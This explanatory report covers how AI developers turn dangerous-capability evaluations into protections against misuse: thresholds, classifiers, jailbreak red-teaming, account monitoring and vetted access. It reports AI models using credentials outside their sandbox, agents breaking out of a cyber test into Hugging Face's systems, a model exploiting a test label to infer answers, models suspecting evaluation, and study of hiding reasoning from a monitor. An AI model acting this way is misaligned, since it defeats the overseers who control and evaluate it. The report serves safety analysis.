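# Beyond Evaluations: Procedures, Infrastructure and Partnerships Against Catastrophic AI Misuse

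## What catastrophic misuse is and why testing a model does not prevent it

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by people to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. The main routes to such harm are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Concern centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, these companies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring conversations or banning accounts.

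An evaluation can show that a model would help someone make a weapon, but it cannot stop them from making it. To stop them, a developer needs procedures for acting on the result, secure computers and ways to pass on warnings. It may also need partners in government and research.

### Misuse, accidents and misaligned models

Most misuse of AI is not catastrophic. People use chatbots to write scam messages or harass others, which does real harm but falls far short of mass casualties. Lesser and catastrophic misuse can appear together. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The weapons research counts as catastrophic misuse, but surveillance does not, and a cyberattack does only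 if it threatens harm on a similar scale, for instance by disabling hospitals across a region.

Intent is harder to establish than scale. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes the users in the biological cases as scientists, and Anthropic says they used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That use alone does not prove they intended to make a weapon, because a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge as a weapon-maker.

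Accidents involve no intent to harm. For example, an engineer might trust faulty code that a model wrote, causing a plant to shut down. Misalignment is a separate danger, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the tests behind their release, treats misalignment and weapons as separate threat models.

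The tests differ too. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. That figure describes the model's own conduct and gives little idea of what a terrorist could get out of the model.

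### What an evaluation measures

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments as procedures for determining whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Testers want to see the model's full capabilities, so they often use a helpful-only version, which does not refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show how much the methods vary. One is a set of virology questions with images, on which the model scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221. In another, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. It produced a workable design against at least one screening method for 2 of 10 target pathogens. A third method, the uplift trial, compares people who have the model with people who do not. Seven chemists with doctorates worked on a chemical-weapon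 scenario with the model, and three worked with the internet only. Anthropic found that the model gave significant help, but that the resulting plans, though plausible on paper, had problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve.

An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the risk of misuse because it tests what people achieve with a model, not only what the model knows. But it is expensive, and a comparison group of three chemists is too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably. The developer then compares results like these with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires it to add safeguards.

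### Two findings from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

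AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The earlier version had finished three, and with so few attempts, chance could account for much of the difference. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

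These networks were easy targets. UK AISI gave the model access to them and told it to attack, no defenders responded, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker can already access.

By December, part of that limit no longer applied. In every completed run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved "Zero Energy", a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team responded, and some Windows protections were off. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according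 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few vetted partners. Its policy defines two levels of chemical and biological danger. At CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. At CB-2, it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though less clearly than earlier models had. It added that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

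The strongest piece of evidence came from a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Six two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, designed a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in three teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

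Six teams is a very small sample, and the graders guessed the time saved rather than measuring it. In a separate trial, five teams drew up catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The June statement is therefore an expert judgement about a model near a threshold. It is still a serious one, because it comes from the company that sells the model. When Mythos 5.2 followed in November, Anthropic again placed it below CB-2.

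### What testing leaves open

None of these test results kept an attacker out; with Mythos 5, the protection came from other steps that Anthropic took. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. When they detect a request in a risky field, they block it or pass it to a less capable model. Only vetted users have access to Mythos 5. Both measures work only if people reach the model through Anthropic. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, could run it without either measure. Anthropic thought that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

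A test also covers only the dangers that its designers thought of. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong about pace rather than the kind of danger, but UK AISI also overlooked a wrongly configured router. The router let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than intended. Nor did UK AISI measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is the case closest to misuse.

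The model's own behaviour also affects how far any test result carries over, though this is a misalignment issue. Help Net Security notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 in-house, and a developer has a stake in the results. It earns money from a release, which gives it a reason to play down danger. It may also have a reason to exaggerate danger, since a frightening model is an impressive one. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview after sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.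 The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, as GPT-5.5 had safeguards too. But readers outside the company could not tell from Anthropic's announcement alone whether it had exaggerated.

A developer that reports its test results honestly still has discretion in how it interprets them. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 belonged below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high a number would have changed that verdict. Without such a number, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer weighed the results carefully or chose the verdict that suited it.

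### The outside partners

Two government bodies do much of the official testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI focuses mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that as of that month it had no permanent legal standing. UK AISI was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

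The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading. It holds classified knowledge of weapon design, which a developer's staff cannot look up.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose website lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It works on common practices and research, and it helps companies, governments and academics share information. It is a partner to each developer, but it also depends on the developers for support.

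METR and SecureBio are third-party evaluators, meaning organisations outside government and the companies. METR is a research non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and it also reviews developers' safety claims. SecureBio specialises in biology. It helped create the virology questions that Anthropic put to Mythos 5, and it developed the DNA-screening test.

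### From voluntary agreements to calls for law

Outside testing of AI models began before the US government made formal agreements with developers. In 2023 Anthropic described how hard it was to build reliable evaluations and said it had let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test its systems. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 but left its core work largely unchanged.

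On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, and by then the two older agreements had been renegotiated to match the administration's priorities. Five large American developers had thus voluntarily agreed to government testing before release. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

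On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter measures. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposal would make testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations mandatory and let regulators block a release. It would also place embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, inside the companies.

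### The argument for partnerships

The case for involving outsiders rests on three premises:

1. Some of the knowledge that a developer needs lies outside the company.
2. Some threats are visible only when several parties pool what they see.
3. A company's word about its own safety needs an independent check.

These arguments are independent, and each supports working with a different kind of partner. A nuclear agency may be indispensable even if pooling information turns out to achieve little.

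A rich company can get some of the knowledge it lacks by hiring experts. Anthropic brought in the consultancy Deloitte to attack its model, and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished data for two tests. But paying experts does not make it legal for them to share classified knowledge. Laboratory work falls somewhere in between. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write workable protocols for recreating a virus than the internet alone did, and that UK AISI checked this in a real laboratory. A developer could in principle pay for such a study. The premise becomes more plausible if outsiders keep finding things that well-funded in-house teams missed.

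The argument for pooling information is that each company sees only its own users, so someone who puts half a question to one company's model and half to another's may look harmless to both. The misuse that Anthropic reported in September weakens this argument somewhat, since the company says it blocked those scientists itself. The argument would be stronger with examples of a warning from elsewhere exposing a user whom a developer had missed.

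A recent case supports the need for an independent check. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a document in which a developer sets out its safety claims and the evidence for them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded its own February verdict. That Anthropic published the lapse itself is a fair point in favor of self-reporting, but the February verdict had stood for about six months by then.

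An outside reviewer would improve on this only if it had enough access to catch such a lapse. METR tested Mythos 5 on the automation of AI research, not on misuse, and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. That agreement is strong evidence only if METR had enough access to find an error in the conclusion.

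## How a developer turns a test result into protection

Frontier developers write safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

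Each company follows a similar procedure. The developer sets a capability threshold, uses test results to decide whether the model has crossed it, and adds safeguards if it has. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and fixes the weaknesses that testers and users report.

### Setting a threshold and comparing results with it

OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. When it simplified its levels in 2025, it explained that a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

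A developer has to set the threshold before it runs the tests. If it waits until it has the results and a product ready to sell, it will be tempted to set the threshold just above those results.

Outsiders have helped with this step from the start. METR first proposed responsible scaling policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 14 outside experts to help choose the score that should count as a warning on three new biology tests, but still found the choice difficult.

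A threshold describes an ability, so a developer has to decide which test scores indicate that a model has it. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Each test had a warning score, which in three of them was roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieved. Astra passed the warning score in three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High capability.

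One of those three results depended on how OpenAI scored refusals, a choice few readers would notice. The test asked about hands-on skills that people rarely write down, and the warning score was 80%. Astra got 63.3% right, but it had refused to answer many questions fully. OpenAI cautiously assumed that the model knew those answers and counted them as correct, which raised the score to 90%.

Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI retired another biology test partly because some early versions of a model had used a label in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

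### Deciding and adding safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership then decides. If nobody has the duty to decide, a developer can release a model without acting on a worrying test score.

It also matters who prepares the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can do little to settle such a dispute, even though the decision relies on the team's work.

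Once OpenAI decides that a model needs safeguards, it adds them in layers. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model checks those and blocks dangerous replies. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses a reply while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

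The layers are necessary because each one lets some attacks through. In a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra on its own refused 91.5% of cyber requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a 91.5% refusal rate will not deter an attacker who can keep trying.

Outside testers can check whether the safeguards work and whether they also block harmless requests. SecureBio tested Astra with requests it thought the model should refuse and with harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

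### Monitoring use

An attacker can spread a dangerous project over several sessions, accounts or products, so OpenAI also looks at what an account does over time. If an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can switch it to a version of the model that refuses more, cut off its access to the strongest functions or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI an identifier for each user, so it can act against one person without shutting down the whole product.

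Without this step, a patient attacker would get unlimited attempts. But monitoring also interrupts honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Repairing and retesting

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI first has to judge how serious it is by checking how much forbidden help it unlocks, and then whether the model still performs well under it. Some jailbreaks make the model worse at the task, and one that produces poor attack code is less urgent than one that produces good code.

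Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks in Astra before its release. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked an attempt, and they sent OpenAI records of their attacks so that its staff could reproduce them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. That search had access to the model's private reasoning and to the internal rules of the safeguards. One part of it used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip. The outside testers had less access, so their failure to find anything is weaker evidence than it first appears.

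OpenAI added protections against the new jailbreaks and said it was still testing them against altered attacks. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no substantial relapse. Retesting matters because a hasty fix may block only the exact wording a tester reported. Speed also matters. In 2025, OpenAI took no more than one business day to repair flaws it had found with CAISI, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

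### How the three frameworks compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all tie safeguards to capability thresholds, but they differ in how early the thresholds take effect. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it plans no release. Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its framework, defines "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons, but since February 2026 it has relied more on regular risk reports, in which it argues that the overall danger is acceptable.

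Each company makes the decision itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the first version of the company's policy created the officer's post. OpenAI's leadership decides with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must accept a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) before a general release.

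The companies involve outsiders at different points. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how the company selects external reviewers for its risk reports, when it involves them and what access they get. OpenAI mostly uses outsiders to test models and safeguards, and it decides for itself when a release warrants such tests. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not brought under control.

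None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a release. OpenAI widened access in November 2026 by signing agreements with four independent evaluators. But their first assignments mainly concern whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the public will learn little from them about misuse.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

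Anthropic promised in its first policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. It removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a revision based on more than two years' experience, and said the new version would make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument was that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

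Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he worried that, without a clear tripwire, danger could grow gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. The exception for competitors is also a problem because it weakens the pledge under competition, when a company feels the most pressure to cut corners and the pledge would be most useful. Anthropic's argument is strongest if a rival's model is as dangerous and less well protected, but outsiders would need evidence about both companies' models to check that.

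OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had released a comparable one (Fortune, 2025). A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it was too vague about how sure OpenAI had to be of its safeguards.

A company that hasn't promised to pause can still do so, and it can also decide on its own when to start again. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and later held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

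### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI acted before it was certain. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

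A separate problem was also slowing OpenAI down. In July, its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. This was misbehaviour by AI agents, not misuse by people, but it led OpenAI to tighten its rules for training and testing all its strongest models. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold before restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

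The August posts show that OpenAI worked out much of its response after the alarm. It defined stricter rules for its research computers in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it did not extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools until 7 August. The critic of the 2025 framework had already pointed out that OpenAI had not decided what it would do about Critical models. A threshold set in advance gives less protection if the company has not also prepared the safeguards that go with it.

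In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

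The most important evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised the model, Astra, but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

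On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to the wider public with its full cyber safeguards on. OpenAI initially reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers. The standard version was so restrictive that it completed only 2.4% of the tasks in which OpenAI asked it to write a sample attack proving that a flaw is real.

Outsiders contributed least to the decisions. OpenAI itself warned of the risk, declared that the threshold had been crossed and approved the release. In the 27 days between the first announcement and the release, no step required an outsider's consent.

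Irregular, an AI security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is the kind of target the Critical threshold concerns, so OpenAI's verdict rested largely on its own laboratory trials. The public could not check those trials because OpenAI reasonably withheld the names of the products, which might still be vulnerable. OpenAI did send the flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check them.

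SecureBio and the four red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards against misuse. UK AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI published UK AISI's findings on whether the model could hide its reasoning from a monitor. That question concerns misaligned models rather than misuse, and UK AISI said it had too little time to study it in depth.

### Restricted release to vetted users

Defenders need many of the abilities that make a model dangerous. A security engineer, for example, often has to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. Developers have responded by giving vetted users access to the strongest functions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now put their most capable cyber tools behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

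Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, together with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to the model to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the bank JPMorganChase and to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic selected organisations whose software many other people depend on, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

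OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is larger and accepts applications. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the two tiers it has had since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as when a company pays experts to break into its own network. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply by proving their identity. Members of Blue must also switch on stronger account security, which matters because an attacker who cannot pass the vetting may try to steal the account of someone who has passed.

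Membership greatly changes what the model will do. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of the tasks that called for a sample attack, compared with 2.4% without it. Even with Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI measured these figures itself.

On 5 November OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers and rated it Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as highly severe. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

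Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so the best evidence of a benefit comes from completed repairs. Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik network devices. MikroTik fixed them, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI reports this example in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The company has an interest in success stories, but the report names the product and the outcome, so others can check it.

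OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a short period to repair their systems before attackers get comparable tools. If that is right, some defenders have to get access to the model first, because releasing it to everyone at once or to no one would waste that period.

The objection is that a private company chooses which defenders get access. OpenAI's list of public partners includes NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency and national bodies in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk, so a legitimate hospital there may have to wait. Many of those given access are customers, which gives the company a commercial reason to favour some defenders over others.

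Repairs to widely used software weaken the objection, because everyone who installs a Firefox update benefits, whether or not OpenAI has vetted them. But these repairs don't help a water company that runs old or custom-built software and has no access to the model. Such a company needs a tool to examine its own systems, and it would get one if it were admitted to the programme.

Some security researchers with access have also complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, since attackers can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The problem is more serious if those models are nearly as capable as Astra, because strict limits would then mainly hold back defenders. If they lag far behind, loosening the limits would give attackers capabilities they cannot get elsewhere.

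Outsiders could help choose the members. Anthropic has done this to some extent by working with the US government to select trusted partners for Mythos 5. That makes the choice less commercial, but a government will put its own country's defenders first.

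## Expert knowledge and experiments a developer cannot supply alone

A capability threshold is only useful if the developer can tell whether a model's dangerous answers are correct. In most subjects, it can hire an expert to check. With nuclear weapons, many of the correct answers are secret, so a company may have neither an answer key nor staff cleared to read one. In biology, much of the knowledge is public, and the harder question is whether a model helps people do the hands-on work, which only a laboratory experiment can test directly.

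### Why a company cannot judge nuclear risk alone

Most US government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if a student works it out alone from library books. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* traces this rule to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which calls such information "restricted data". People who pass it on with reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop them before they publish.

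Using public sources is no defence. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material, and the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print it. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing the ideas together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. Language models also combine scattered public facts, so Zhang and Henderson think a model's output could count as restricted data too. This is their reading of the law, and the 1979 decision does not bind other courts.

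If they are right, a company's staff might create restricted data by getting a model to produce a weapon design during testing, and could not confirm that they had succeeded without access to the real designs.

In the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI said that it had used no classified information or restricted data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. OpenAI believed that o1 could not meaningfully help make one, but said that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

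Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that some OpenAI researchers have security clearances and would advise the national laboratories on how they use the company's models. But a clearance does not let them copy classified material into their employer's test suite.

### How Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier

Anthropic began working with NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, in April 2024. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment, looking for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

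NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, so the government could share the indicators without revealing its secrets.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen. To test it, the company needed examples with known labels, but NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate synthetic ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the process.

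In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was running on part of Claude traffic. It also promised to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, so that other developers could build something similar with NNSA.

Real conversations were harder to classify than synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people discussing current affairs. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running. That is a good sign, but people who want to build a weapon may be harder to catch, because they have every reason to sound like students, whereas red-teamers in a routine test write deliberately alarming prompts.

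### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic's short announcement gives a single figure for the classifier's performance, 96% accuracy. The company's full report gives three:

- The detection rate, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flagged, was 94.8%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flagged by mistake, was zero.
- The accuracy, the share of all prompts that it labelled correctly, was 96.2%.

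These numbers are easy to mix up. The 5.2% error refers to harmful conversations that the classifier missed, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described it as harmless conversations marked as harmful and had to be corrected.

Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test, which can be calculated from the three figures. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were harmful. In a test of 300, that is about 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones.

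Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves rates up to about 3/*n*, or about 3.75% with 80 prompts.

At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 37,500 out of every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The true figure could be far lower, and Anthropic's experience with real traffic suggests the classifier is useful. But Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate down to one in 10,000.

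The false-alarm rate matters so much because real weapons queries are rare. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95. With a false-alarm rate of 3.75%, reviewers would have to find those 95 among more than 37,000 flagged conversations, so about one flag in 400 would be real. With a rate of one in 10,000, about half would be. Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would still be 99.99% accurate.

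The detection rate may also be lower in real use. Anthropic wrote the test prompts from NNSA's examples, so they probably resemble the cases the classifier was built to recognise. A spy may phrase things in a way that neither Anthropic nor NNSA thought of.

NNSA's involvement makes the result more credible than a company's own test, because the agency could tell whether the labels were right. But neither partner could fully measure how well the classifier works in practice, because NNSA did not see users' conversations and Anthropic did not see the classified knowledge behind the indicators.

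### Whether the models know enough to be dangerous

WIRED reported in 2025 that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thought the project was premised on nuclear abilities that the models lacked. If a model has never been trained on sensitive nuclear data, testers may find nothing because there is nothing to find, so their results are little evidence of how thorough their questions were. She also objected that the arrangement could bring sensitive government data to lightly regulated private companies. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, involves building protections before a risk arrives.

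Khlaaf is right that a reassuring result would be ambiguous. Anthropic's account does not describe what NNSA's testers found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models could provide any information worth protecting. But a model may not need secret training data to be dangerous. Zhang and Henderson recall that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work.

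Phillips did not have a bomb. A weapon also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and no chatbot can provide. This makes nuclear misuse less likely than the secrecy around it might suggest. The classifier is still a reasonable precaution if it raises few false alarms, because waiting to build one until a model becomes dangerous would leave the model without one for many months.

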